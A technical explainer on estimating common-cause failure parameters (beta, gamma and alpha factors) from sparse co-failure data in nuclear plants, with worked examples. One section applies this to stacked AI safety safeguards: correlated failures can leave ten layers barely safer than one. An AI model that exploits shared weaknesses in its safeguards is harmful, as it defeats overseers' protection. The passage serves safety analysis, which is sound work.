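# Estimating the common-mode failure parameter from past co-failures, and the limits set by sparse data

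## What the common-mode failure parameter measures

A common-mode failure is the failure of two or more redundant components through one shared cause. The common-mode failure parameter, in its simplest form the beta factor, is the fraction of a component's unreliability that comes from such causes. Reliability engineers need it because the safety of a system with several safeguards depends less on how often each one fails than on how often one cause disables them all. They estimate it mainly from records of equipment that failed together, and such records are sparse.

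A redundant group is a set of components that do the same job, so that the system keeps working as long as enough of them work, often just one. A demand is an occasion on which a component has to work, such as a start signal for a standby pump or a fire for a smoke alarm. Two components fail independently if the failure of one does not change the other's chance of failing. The probability that both fail on the same demand is the product of their separate probabilities, so two independent components that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in 10,000. Three such components fail together once in a million demands.

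On 5 May 1983 Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984), a low oil pressure light came on for one engine during the descent, and the captain shut that engine down and turned back. Soon the oil gauges for all three engines read zero. The crew suspected the instruments and radioed that the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions". Five minutes after the radio call a second engine stopped, and the third stopped five minutes later. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down. They landed at Miami on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

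The captain's figure was reasonable for independent engines. Even if an engine lost its oil on one flight in a hundred, which no airline would tolerate, three independent engines would all do so on only one flight in a million. But mechanics had fitted all three engines with magnetic chip detectors, which are part of the oil system, without their O-ring seals, and oil leaked out of every engine. The spare engines offered very little protection against that mistake. The Safety Board also faulted the airline's management for its weak response to similar earlier incidents.

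Most engineering texts call an event of this kind a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, treat common-mode failures as a subcategory and remark that the field has no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis. The two terms mean the same thing below because the distinction does not affect the arithmetic.

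### The beta factor

Let each of two identical components fail with probability p on a demand. The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of p that comes from causes which also defeat the other component. A shared cause then strikes with probability βp, and each component fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p. The pair fails if the shared cause strikes, or if two separate failures happen to coincide:

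joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

(The sum counts twice the rare demand on which both things happen. For small p the error is negligible.)

If p = 0.01 and β is zero, the formula reduces to p², or 0.0001. If β is instead 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is about 0.00009, for a total of about 0.00059. The pair then fails almost six times as often as it would if all failures were independent, even though only 5 per cent of each component's failures come from a shared cause.

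Adding a third component hardly helps. Three separate failures coincide with probability (0.0095)³, less than one in a million, but the shared term stays at 0.0005, so the total is about 0.00050. Three independent components would fail together with probability 0.000001, about five hundred times less. Under this model, adding components cannot bring the joint failure probability below βp, so redundancy can improve on a single component by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here and would be 10 if β were 0.1.

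How soon that floor matters also depends on how reliable the components are. For a pair, shared causes produce more joint failures than coincidence does once β is larger than roughly p. In the example, they account for about 85 per cent of joint failures. If an engineer replaces the components with ones ten times as reliable and β stays at 0.05, the share rises to 98 per cent. β therefore matters more when components are more reliable, because coincident independent failures fall with the square of p, while shared failures fall only in proportion to p.

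Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, gives a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for logic units and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for the valves or switches that the logic units control. With p = 0.01 and β at 0.5 per cent, a third component is worth having, since it cuts the joint failure probability from about 0.00015 to 0.00005. With β at 10 per cent, a third component cuts that probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100.

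The parameter comes from nuclear reactor safety. K. N. Fleming introduced it in the mid-1970s; his report on the subject, *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, dates from 1974, though later writers usually cite 1975. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes the beta model as the first that analysts applied to common-cause events in practical risk studies. The model lasted because it needs only one number beyond the total failure rate of a pump or valve, which an analyst can usually find in general sources. The guide adds that estimates of beta do not appear to vary much between widely different types of component. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988) notes that where no data exist, it is cheaper to ask an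 expert for one number than for several.

### Ten safeguards

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards on AI systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. They compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to a set of ten that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the ten are independent, the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 0.1, the same as using just one of them.

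These cases correspond to β = 0 and β = 1. Values in between give failure probabilities much closer to the β = 1 case than one might guess. With β at 0.1, the shared term is 0.01 and the chance of ten separate failures is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the total is effectively 0.01. That is a hundred million times the independent figure and the same as the failure probability of the single technique with which Dung and Mai began. For the ten safeguards' combined failure probability to be near 10⁻¹⁰, β would have to be about one in a billion.

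Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails independently of the others to a more reliable one that fails along with them. The formula supports this inference, because once the shared term dominates, lowering one safeguard's independent failure rate barely changes the chance that the whole system fails. Making the system safer then requires weakening the shared cause.

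### The assumption that a shared cause defeats the whole group

In a group of two components, a shared cause that fails more than one component must fail both. In a larger group, the beta-factor model makes the strong assumption that a shared cause always fails every component. It therefore cannot represent a shared cause that fails exactly two components in a group of three.

Rausand and Lundteigen bring this out by comparing two safety systems whose channels can fail unnoticed between regular tests. One has two channels and works if either of them works. The other has three and needs any two. Write λ for the rate at which a channel fails and τ for the time between tests. The average probability that the system fails on a demand is then approximately

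- one out of two: ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2
- two out of three: ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

The independent term is three times as large in the system that needs two working channels. The shared term is the same in both systems because a shared cause is assumed to defeat every channel, however many the system needs. With λτ = 0.02 (an average p of 0.01) and β = 0.05, the shared term is 0.0005 in both systems, while the independent terms are about 0.00012 and 0.00036.

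The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide acknowledges that, contrary to the model's assumption, common-cause events in the operating history of nuclear plants have not always disabled every redundant component. It nevertheless reports that the model can give reasonable, slightly pessimistic answers for groups of up to three or four components, and it recommends models with more parameters when larger groups matter. Kelly and Hemphill found much larger errors when they tested estimation methods on artificial failure records generated from known probabilities. The beta method sometimes overstated the probability of joint failure by several orders of magnitude.

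The size of the error depends on how far shared causes spread. The guide describes an extended model with a second parameter, gamma, which is the probability that a shared cause that has defeated two components also defeats a third. The beta model in effect sets gamma to 1. If gamma is 0.5 in the earlier example of three components, the probability that all three fail drops from 0.00050 to about 0.00025. The limit on how far redundancy can reduce the failure probability is therefore partly a product of the model. The 0.01 for ten safeguards should not be read as a prediction, because it assumes that every shared cause defeats all ten, and ten is well beyond the group size for which the guide considers the beta model accurate. If shared causes defeated only six or seven of the safeguards, the system would be considerably safer than that figure implies.

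### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the pair with p = 0.01 and β = 0.05 meets a million demands. Component A fails on 10,000 of them. In 500 of those failures, or 5%, the cause is shared and B fails too. In the other 9,500, A fails independently, and B also fails by coincidence in about 90 of them.

The *joint failure probability per demand*, which is what ultimately matters for safety, is 590 in a million, or 0.00059. *Beta* is 500 out of 10,000, or 0.05. The *probability that B fails given that A has failed* is higher, at 590 out of 10,000, or 0.059, because it also counts coincidental failures. The *correlation coefficient* measures how far the joint failure probability exceeds the independent value, on a scale where 1 means that the components always fail together. For two components with the same p, it is (joint failure − p²) / (p(1 − p)), or 0.050 here.

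Three of the four are nearly equal here, which helps to explain why people mix them up. They separate as p grows:

| | p = 0.01, β = 0.05 | p = 0.1, β = 0.05 | p = 0.1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure per demand | 0.00059 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Beta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability that B fails, given that A failed | 0.059 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0 |

The last column describes two fully independent components. B still fails on a tenth of the occasions when A fails, because B fails on a tenth of all occasions. Anyone who took that tenth for beta would infer a shared cause where none exists. The wording of the definitions makes this mistake easy. Rausand and Lundteigen note that beta can also be read as the conditional probability that a failure *is* a common-cause failure, given that a component has failed. This probability concerns the cause of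 A's failure, so B's coincidental failures do not count toward it.

When operators find one component out of service, they can use the probability that B fails given that A has failed to judge how far to trust the others. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, distinguish three ways to treat this situation in a nuclear plant's risk model. If inspectors know that the fault is confined to A, B keeps its usual failure probability, 0.01 in the example. If nobody knows the cause, B's probability rises to about 0.059. The most cautious treatment counts B as already failed. Bäckström and colleagues warn that when a common cause remains possible, the calculated risk can rise enough to rule out further operation of the plant.

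Unlike beta, the correlation coefficient can also be negative, when the failure of one component makes the failure of the other less likely. It can also be small even when shared causes make the whole group far more likely to fail. Any two of the ten safeguards with p = 0.1 and β = 0.1 have a correlation of only 0.09, which would count as weak in most fields, yet all ten fail together a hundred million times as often as independent ones would. Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. Two groups of ten can have the same correlation for every pair but very different probabilities that all ten fail, depending on whether the shared causes tend to affect only two components or the entire group.

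Kelly and Hemphill also warn that beta is a ratio of component failures, not of events, so a single shared cause that disables two components counts as two failures. They found that specialists had trouble with this distinction when using a rival parameter, the C-factor, which analysts introduced in a safety study of the Swedish reactor Ringhals 2 as the ratio of common-cause events to independent failures. In the million demands above, that is 500 events to about 19,000 independent failures of A or B, or 0.026. Some practitioners instead use the rate of component failures from shared causes as the numerator, which gives 0.053 and leads to the same estimates as beta.

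## Finding and classifying co-failures in the record

The arithmetic above started from known totals, such as 500 shared failures in a million demands. Analysts who estimate beta from experience start with thousands of failure reports. Most of these describe one broken component at one plant, and the analysts have to decide which reports belong together.

Idaho National Laboratory finds and classifies co-failures for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, following the commission's 2007 manual, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*. Its staff begin by defining the redundant group, such as the two emergency diesel generators that supply one reactor when the grid fails. They also define the boundary of each component. A generator's boundary would normally include its own fuel pump but not a cooling-water system that serves half the plant.

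The analysts then search three sources for failures. Plant operators must send the first, Licensee Event Reports, to the regulator after certain kinds of event. The Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System covers component failures from 1980 through 1996, and the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange covers those since 1997. An analyst reads the reports and separates independent failures from co-failures. For each co-failure, the analyst codes what failed and how, what caused it, why the cause affected more than one component, how badly each component had deteriorated, and how the staff found out. A second analyst checks the coding and outside experts review it. These checks are needed because the analyst often has to code from a few lines that a plant engineer wrote for another purpose.

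### Four criteria

An event enters the database as a co-failure only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Two or more individual components failed, were degraded, or had a defect that would have made them fail if a demand had come. Failures and degradation that appear during routine tests count.
2. The failures fell within a period short enough to put in doubt the success of the mission assumed in the plant's risk assessment. For a diesel generator, the mission is typically to start and then run for a set number of hours.
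3. A single shared cause and coupling mechanism produced them.
4. They occurred inside the established component boundary.

The first condition is broader than co-failure as we have used the term so far, because it includes degraded pumps that may still work. If the same bearing is badly worn in two pumps, that is evidence of a shared cause even if both pumps would have run that day, so the analysts keep the event and reduce its weight later.

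The fourth condition prevents double counting. If a switchboard fails and two healthy pumps stop for lack of power, the pumps do not count as failed. Risk analysts usually model the switchboard as a separate component, so if they also counted the event as a co-failure of the pumps, the plant's risk model would include the same hazard twice.

### Cause and coupling factor

Analysts code the shared cause, which explains why a component failed, separately from the coupling factor, which explains why the same cause affected the others. On Flight 855 the cause was the missing seals, and the coupling factor was that mechanics had done the same job in the same way on every engine. If they had made the mistake on only one engine, the cause would have been the same, but the other two engines would have been sound.

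The cause codes cover faults internal to a component such as wear, errors of design, manufacture or installation, environmental stress, and human actions and procedures, with a further group for everything else. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts coupling factors into five classes:

- *quality*, as when two valves come from the same faulty batch;
- *design*, as when two pumps contain the same undersized part;
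- *maintenance*, as when one technician adjusts both valves from the same wrong procedure;
- *operation*, as when operators follow an instruction that leaves both pumps shut off from their water supply;
- *environment*, as when both components stand in a room that floods.

Separating the two is useful because a plant can address either one. It can correct the faulty procedure, or it can have different people service the two valves in different weeks, which also protects against mistakes nobody has made yet.

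Analysts can also use coded causes to test common assumptions about where shared failures come from. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main causes of complete co-failures are human actions in the design or operation of components, and that manufacturing deficiencies matter less. Stricter factory inspection would therefore not prevent most of these failures.

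### Giving an uncertain event a fractional weight

Many reports leave doubt about whether two components failed together. One component may only have been degraded, the failures may have been discovered weeks apart, or they may have had similar causes rather than a shared one. The manual has a rule for each of these doubts and another for events that combine them.

The rules produce an impact vector, which lists a weight for each possible number of failed components. For a group of two components, the weights are F₀ for no failures, F₁ for one failure and F₂ for two. An event that was certainly a double failure is written as [0, 0, 1], and one that was certainly a single failure is written as [0, 1, 0].

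A hypothetical plant tests each of its two diesel generators every 30 days, with the two tests 15 days apart. On 1 June generator A fails to start. Mechanics find its fuel filter clogged and replace it the same day. On 16 June generator B starts but has trouble reaching full power, and mechanics find its filter partly clogged. Both generators burn fuel from the same delivery, which probably carried the dirt, although B's filter was also overdue for replacement.

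*Degradation.* The analyst gives each component a value p for how close it came to complete failure. A failed outright, so p = 1 for A. B was degraded, and a value of 0.5 treats it as having an even chance of failing in a real emergency. If the two faults were one event, the weights would be

- F₀ = (1 − 1)(1 − 0.5) = 0
- F₁ = 1 × (1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- F₂ = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The timing factor q is the weight given to the possibility that the faults were close enough in time to count as one event. B passed its previous test on 17 May. If its filter was equally likely to have begun clogging on any day between then and 16 June, there is an even chance that clogging began before mechanics repaired A on 1 June, so q = 0.5.

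The shared-cause factor c is the analyst's confidence that one cause produced both faults. The shared fuel delivery raises c, while the overdue filter lowers it. Suppose the analyst settles on c = 0.8.

The event then counts as shared with weight cq = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and as two separate faults with the remaining weight of 0.6:

| Interpretation | F₀ | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared event (weight 0.4) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
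| Separate fault in A (weight 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Separate fault in B (weight 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The incident adds 0.2 to the record's count of double failures and 1.1 to its count of single ones. The entries sum to more than 1 because the second interpretation involves two events. The number of failed components is still correct, because 1.1 from single failures plus 2 × 0.2 from double failures makes 1.5, the sum of the two degradation values. The timing and shared-cause factors determine how many of those 1.5 failures belong to double failures, but not the total.

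Five incidents like this one add as much to the count as one certain double failure, but they are weaker evidence because the five may include several real co-failures or none.

The result also depends heavily on judgement. An analyst who thought B's filter was only slightly clogged and gave B 0.1 would add 0.04 to the count of double failures. Another who kept 0.5 for B but was sure that the dirty fuel had affected both machines before 1 June would add 0.5, more than twelve times as much. One analyst's judgement about one filter can noticeably shift an estimate based on three or four co-failures, though such differences may largely average out in a record with hundreds.

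### Independent failures that nobody reports

Beta is a fraction, so an error in the denominator distorts it as much as an error in the numerator. Suppose pairs of pumps at several plants have had 10 double failures (20 failed pumps) and 380 independent failures. Beta is then 20/400, or 0.05. If the plants report all the double failures but only half of the independent ones, the estimate becomes 20/210, or 0.095. If they report only a quarter of the independent failures, it rises to 0.17.

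Reporting rules can skew the record in this direction. US regulations require a Licensee Event Report when one cause disables two independent trains of a safety system (a train is one of the redundant sets of equipment that can each do the job). They generally do not require one when a single pump fails and its backup is still available. A database built from those reports alone would hold most of the double failures and a much smaller share of the single ones. The two equipment-failure systems help supply the missing single failures, to the extent that plants enter their routine failures in them.

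If the analyst takes p from the same incomplete record as β, p is too low by the same factor that makes β too high, and the two errors cancel in the shared term βp. If p comes from a more complete source, βp is too high, and so is the estimated joint failure probability.

Missed co-failures, by contrast, make the estimate of beta too low. Staff may repair two valves under separate work orders and never connect the faults, particularly if they appear on different shifts. The analyst then counts two independent failures.

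### Groups, repeated reports and hidden faults

The way an analyst groups redundant components affects which co-failures are recorded. Suppose a plant has four diesel generators, two from each of two manufacturers. An analyst could treat them as one group of four or as two pairs, but neither grouping is right for every cause. If a defect in one manufacturer's fuel pump disables both of its generators, an analyst using one group records a partial failure, two out of four, while an analyst using pairs records a complete failure, two out of two. If bad fuel later stops all four generators, the first analyst correctly records a failure of four, but the second records two double failures, and the count no longer shows that the plant lost every generator at once.

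Chatri and colleagues describe an exchange that pools co-failure data from several countries. It defines a group fairly narrowly, as similar components that perform the same function in the same system of the same plant. Some causes also affect components outside such a group. Chatri and colleagues report that members of the exchange have analysed 87 events that involved more than one reactor unit and 25 that crossed from one system to another. Members have also begun to collect events in which a subtle dependency contributed to failures of different types of component, often in electrical power systems or systems with connected piping. They have collected nine so far, with no observation time recorded. Chatri and colleagues expect such events to affect calculated risk strongly, because one cause can disable several safety functions. However, nobody can estimate a rate from these nine events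 without a defined population to observe.

Repeated reports cause a simpler error. One failure can appear both in a Licensee Event Report and in an equipment database, and an analyst who misses the overlap counts it twice. A single cause can also produce several reports over a period of months if the first repair does not remove it. Counting and classification errors change the estimate most when the record is small. Suppose a record contains two double failures and 76 independent ones, so that beta is 4/80, or 0.05. If staff logged one of the double failures as two unrelated faults, the estimate falls to 0.025. If the analyst instead counts one double failure twice, the estimate rises to 0.073.

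Standby equipment adds another difficulty because it can be broken for weeks before anyone notices. The record gives the date someone discovered the fault, usually during a test, but the fault may have begun at any time since the last successful test. Two generators that fail tests two weeks apart may have been out of order together for most of that time or never. The international exchange allows for this by counting impairments as one event if a shared cause produced them within two inspection periods. Its members also record the test interval and whether tests take place together or in rotation, so analysts can later judge how long two faults could have overlapped.

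Tests also miss some faults. Starting a generator without connecting a load will not show that it stalls at full power, so two generators can share such a defect without it entering the record until a real emergency. Under the first of the four US criteria, analysts can count the defect if someone finds it another way, but otherwise both generators appear sound in the record.

### The American and international collections

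The 2020 update of Idaho National Laboratory's US estimates, the current set, uses only the most recent 15 years of data. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* explains this as a compromise between reflecting current performance and keeping enough data. The 15-year limit excludes everything in the older Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System, which stopped in 1996. The laboratory publishes the parameters with their probability distributions, along with separate estimates by cause.

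The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025) explains that most countries experience too few co-failures for a meaningful analysis of their own. Several countries therefore set up the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994. It has operated since 1997 under the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Its current members are Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, which operate 202 reactor units, about 48 per cent of the world's total.

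ICDE members collect data on common-cause events and on the component groups in which they could have happened, including groups that never had one. An event is the impairment of two or more components over a relevant period as the direct result of a shared cause. Impairment covers complete failure, reduced ability to do the job, and faults that have only begun to develop. For each group, members record the number and type of components, the observation period and the number of independent failures, so the data can be used to estimate how often events occur as well as to count them.

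At the end of March 2026, ICDE held 2,197 events from about 209,000 group-years. A group-year is one redundant group observed for one year. The figures below come from Chatri and colleagues, except for the last column, which is the number of group-years divided by the number of complete co-failures.

| Component type | Events | All components failed | At least two failed, but not all | Group-years | Group-years per complete co-failure |
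|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 44 | 40,242 | 840 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 21 | 7,259 | 200 |
| Safety and relief valves | 306 | 22 | 44 | 17,437 | 790 |
| Motor-operated valves | 200 | 10 | 37 | 32,497 | 3,200 |
| Circuit breakers | 121 | 7 | 29 | 26,467 | 3,800 |
| Digital control equipment | 10 | 5 | 0 | 59 | 12 |
| All types, including others | 2,197 | 173 | 267 | 209,430 | 1,200 |

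Two or more components failed completely in only 440 of the 2,197 events, a fifth of the total. In the other 1,757, at most one failed completely, and the rest of the affected components were degraded or showed early signs of trouble. Counting all 2,197 as full co-failures would greatly exaggerate the danger. The pattern is the same for diesel generators. In an earlier study, ICDE members examined 143 events that affected every generator in a group, but the whole database contains only 36 in which every generator failed. Any estimate from these data therefore depends heavily on the degradation values in the impact vector.

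Diesel generators have an event about once in 18 group-years, five times the average rate for all component types. Complete co-failures are much rarer, occurring about once in 200 group-years. A country with 20 such groups would expect one about every ten years, and a country with a single group would probably never see one. The last column doesn't reliably show which equipment is more vulnerable, because group sizes differ and a cause can more easily disable both members of a pair than all the members of a large group.

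The high rate for digital control equipment, one complete co-failure in 12 group-years, needs particular caution. It is based on only five events in 59 group-years, and it would overstate the true rate by an unknown amount if members tended to add a group to the collection because something had gone wrong in it. The members plan to concentrate on qualitative lessons from these events.

Pooling data from different countries works only if their analysts would code the same event in the same way. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* page likewise calls for a common understanding among the users of foreign experience. ICDE has a general coding guideline and a specific one for each type of component. A central operating agent checks submissions against these guidelines and verifies the data with the national coordinators. Chatri and colleagues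 put the time from the first draft of a guideline to the start of data exchange at one and a half to two years, with another two to four years before the final report.

The access rules encourage members to submit complete records. A country that submits all its experience with diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can see everyone else's for the same period, however few plants it has or events it found. A member with no co-failures to report therefore still gets access, and its years without them count in the denominator. Only members who have contributed can use the database, because the Nuclear Energy Agency treats confidentiality of the raw data as a condition of the project. Other researchers can read the published reports but cannot recode the events to see how much an estimate depends on the original analysts' judgement.

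Nordic analysts have built a data book from the ICDE records. They convert the events to impact vectors, then derive the failure probabilities and alpha factors that a plant's risk analysts need. Finland, Sweden and the United States all contribute to ICDE, so the three collections share some events. Agreement between their estimates is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the data were separate.

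## Calculating the parameter from counts

After coding every report as an impact vector, analysts add the vectors. For a group of m components, the sum gives the counts n₁, n₂, …, nₘ, where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed. The counts are rarely whole numbers because doubtful events have fractional weights. The count n₁ includes independent failures and events in which a cause that could have spread affected only one component.

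An alpha factor is one count divided by the total:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

In a pair of components, α₂ is the fraction of failure events in which both failed. Stott, Britton and colleagues point out in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that the US nuclear database does not record the number of demands, but this calculation does not need it.

Beta counts failed components instead of events:

β = (2n₂ + 3n₃ + … + mnₘ) / (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃ + … + mnₘ)

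For a pair, β is 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂), which equals 2α₂/(1 + α₂), so it is almost twice α₂ when co-failures are rare. This conversion holds if operators test both components at the same time, and a different one applies if they test them in turn.

### Pairs of components in US reactors, 1995–2005

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021), in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, reproduce a calculation from 321 common-cause events at US reactors between 1995 and 2005. For groups of two, the adjusted counts are 2,129.4 single-failure events and 37.87 double-failure events. Then

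- α₂ = 37.87 / 2,167.3 = 0.0175
- β = 75.7 / 2,205.1 = 0.034

These inputs are partly estimates. The single failures include an estimated 2,023.1 independent failures in pairs. The analysts had only one total for groups of every size, with an average of 6.41 components per group, so they multiplied it by 2/6.41 to estimate the share for pairs.

The remaining 106.3 single failures and 19.8 of the double failures come from 289 partial co-failures, most of which happened in larger groups. The analysts converted each co-failure to its equivalent for a pair. Suppose two diesel generators fail in a group of four. The four generators form six pairs. One pair contains both failed generators, four contain one, and one contains neither. The event therefore adds 1/6 to n₂ and 4/6 to n₁.

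The other 18.1 double failures represent complete co-failures. The record held 25 of these in pairs, but the analysts replaced that count with a value from a smooth curve fitted to the share of co-failures that were complete in groups of each size. With the observed 25, α₂ would be 0.0206 and β would be 0.040. Using either the smoothed or the observed count is defensible, but the choice changes β by about a sixth, even in a record far larger than most analysts have.

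### Groups of three or more

For groups of three, the same calculation gives n₁ = 3,151.2, n₂ = 42.9 and n₃ = 19.1, so β is 0.043. Under the beta-factor model, the probability that one shared cause makes all three components fail would be 0.043p, where p is the failure probability of a single component. But in more than two-thirds of these co-failures, only two of the three components failed.

Gamma, the second parameter met earlier, corrects for this, and the multiple Greek letter model adds another parameter for each further component, beginning with delta for the fourth. Analysts estimate both from counts of failed components:

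- γ = (3n₃ + 4n₄ + …) / (2n₂ + 3n₃ + 4n₄ + …)
- δ = (4n₄ + …) / (3n₃ + 4n₄ + …)

For the groups of three, γ is 57.3/143.2, or 0.40. The probability that a shared cause disables all three is βγp, or 0.017p, so the beta model's estimate is too high by a factor of 2.5.

Analysts who know the number of demands on the group, N, can skip the ratios and estimate each probability directly. Let Qₖ be the probability that a shared cause defeats one particular set of k components and no others, and let C(m,k) be the number of such sets in a group of m. The basic parameter estimate is

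Qₖ = nₖ / (C(m,k) × N)

Kelly and Hemphill show that the basic parameter and multiple Greek letter methods give identical answers when all the data come from groups of one size. The alpha factor method uses the same counts, so for such data the choice among the three is a matter of convenience. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, prefer alpha factors to Greek letters because analysts can estimate alpha factors directly from test failures.

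All three methods need observed failures of every size, from two components up to m. The binomial failure rate model needs less data because it describes how co-failures arise. It assumes that shocks hit the group at a constant rate μ and that each shock causes each component to fail with the same probability f, independently of the others. Three parameters (μ, f and the independent failure rate) then describe a group of any size, so an analyst can extrapolate from double failures to the probability of an unobserved ninefold failure.

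In a group of three, the best estimate of f is 3n₃/(n₂ + 3n₃), or 0.57 with the reactor counts. The 62 co-failures then imply about 102 shocks, of which about 32 would have disabled one component and 8 none at all. For this reason, Stott and colleagues note that nobody can read the shock rate directly from a failure record.

With three components the model always reproduces n₂ and n₃ exactly, so testing its assumptions requires larger groups. For groups of four, the adjusted reactor counts are 55.3 double, 16.3 triple and 16.2 quadruple failures. The best-fitting binomial model (f ≈ 0.51) predicts about 47, 32 and 8, which is only half the observed number of complete failures. The counts come partly from conversion and curve-fitting, so this comparison is an illustration rather than a proper test. But C. L. Atwood, who developed the estimators for this model, had already found in 1980 that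 it underestimated the probability of losing a whole group. He added lethal shocks, which occur at a separate rate ω and always cause every component to fail. If f is estimated from the double and triple failures alone, it falls to 0.31, and ordinary shocks account for only about 2 of the 16 quadruple failures, so the other 14 would have to come from lethal shocks.

Kelly and Hemphill recommend the beta factor method for a first screening of a risk model, because it needs the least information and errs on the high side. For accurate estimates they prefer the basic parameter method, or the multiple Greek letter method when the number of demands is unknown. They reserve the binomial model with lethal shocks for data too sparse for either, provided that analysts can tell which shocks were lethal and which single failures came from a shared cause. They also want evidence that failures follow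 the binomial pattern, but testing for this takes a fairly large data set, and analysts with that much data would seldom need the model.

### Tests at the same time or in turn

Most demands on standby equipment are tests, so the test schedule affects what a count of double failures means. Some plants test both components of a pair in one session (non-staggered testing). Others test them at different times (staggered testing), but check the second immediately if the first fails.

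A joint session offers one chance to find a shared failure. Separate sessions offer two, because a test of either component would reveal it. The chances of finding an independent failure stay the same, since only a test of A reveals a fault confined to A. Let Q₁ be the probability that one particular component fails alone and Q₂ the probability that a shared cause defeats both, so that β = Q₂/(Q₁ + Q₂). Over N rounds, in each of which staff test both components once, the expected counts are:

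| | Tests at the same time | Tests in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Single failures, n₁ | 2NQ₁ | 2NQ₁ |
| Double failures, n₂ | NQ₂ | 2NQ₂ |
| Formula that recovers β | 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂) | n₂/(n₁ + n₂) |

The formula in the right-hand column is α₂. With Q₁ = 0.0095, Q₂ = 0.0005 and 10,000 rounds, simultaneous tests would find about 190 single failures and 5 double ones, while tests in turn would find 190 and 10. Each formula gives the true β of 0.05 for its own column. Applying the left-hand formula to data from tests in turn gives a β of 0.095, and applying the right-hand formula to data from simultaneous tests gives 0.026.

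For larger groups, Qₖ is p × kαₖ / (C(m−1,k−1) × αₜ) under simultaneous testing, where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ. Under staggered testing, it is p × αₖ / C(m−1,k−1). The ratio between the two grows with k, so using the wrong formula puts the probability of losing four components off by a factor of nearly four.

The US data for 1995–2005 mix both kinds of schedule in unknown proportions, so on this reasoning they support a β for pairs between 0.0175 and 0.034.

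Diesel generators are a clearer case. US operating rules call for a check on the second generator within 24 hours of finding the first one inoperable, and Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, therefore treats their failures as the product of staggered tests. His counts, converted to pairs, give these values of β:

| Failure | n₁ | n₂ | β, tests at the same time | β, tests in turn |
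|---|---|---|---|---|
| To start | 145.4 | 1.00 | 0.0136 | 0.0068 |
| To take up load and run at first | 174.6 | 0.17 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 |
| To keep running | 178.7 | 1.38 | 0.0152 | 0.0077 |

Using the correct schedule halves β in every row. The small counts are a weakness, since the three rows together contain only six co-failures. The β for starting depends on one incident in 2009 and would be zero without it.

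Degonish then blends these estimates with wider experience and converts them to joint failure probabilities, which he finds are generally close whichever test schedule he assumes. That agreement appears to come from an error in his table. For failures to start, his formula for simultaneous tests gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the table lists 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, and only the larger figure makes the single and joint probabilities add up to the generator's total. Once the missing factor of two is restored, the schedule matters as much for the joint probability as for β. He recommends assuming by default that published US estimates reflect non-staggered testing, and recalculating them where analysts can show that tests were staggered, at least for diesel generators.

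Krcal and Bäckström describe how hidden faults lead to the same factor for a different reason. Suppose a plant tests each of two generators every 30 days. If it tests both on the same day, a shared fault that develops between tests stays hidden for 15 days on average. If the tests are 15 days apart, the next test of either generator reveals the fault, and the average falls to 7.5 days. The number of recorded double failures is the same under both schedules, but with the tests spaced apart, the generators spend half as long out of order together.

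When one plant borrows another's data, the two explanations can lead to different formulas. If failures arise at the moment of demand, the right formula depends on the test schedule at the plant that supplied the data. If faults develop unseen between tests, it depends on the borrowing plant's own test schedule, which determines how long a fault lasts. Failure records seldom show clearly which case applies.

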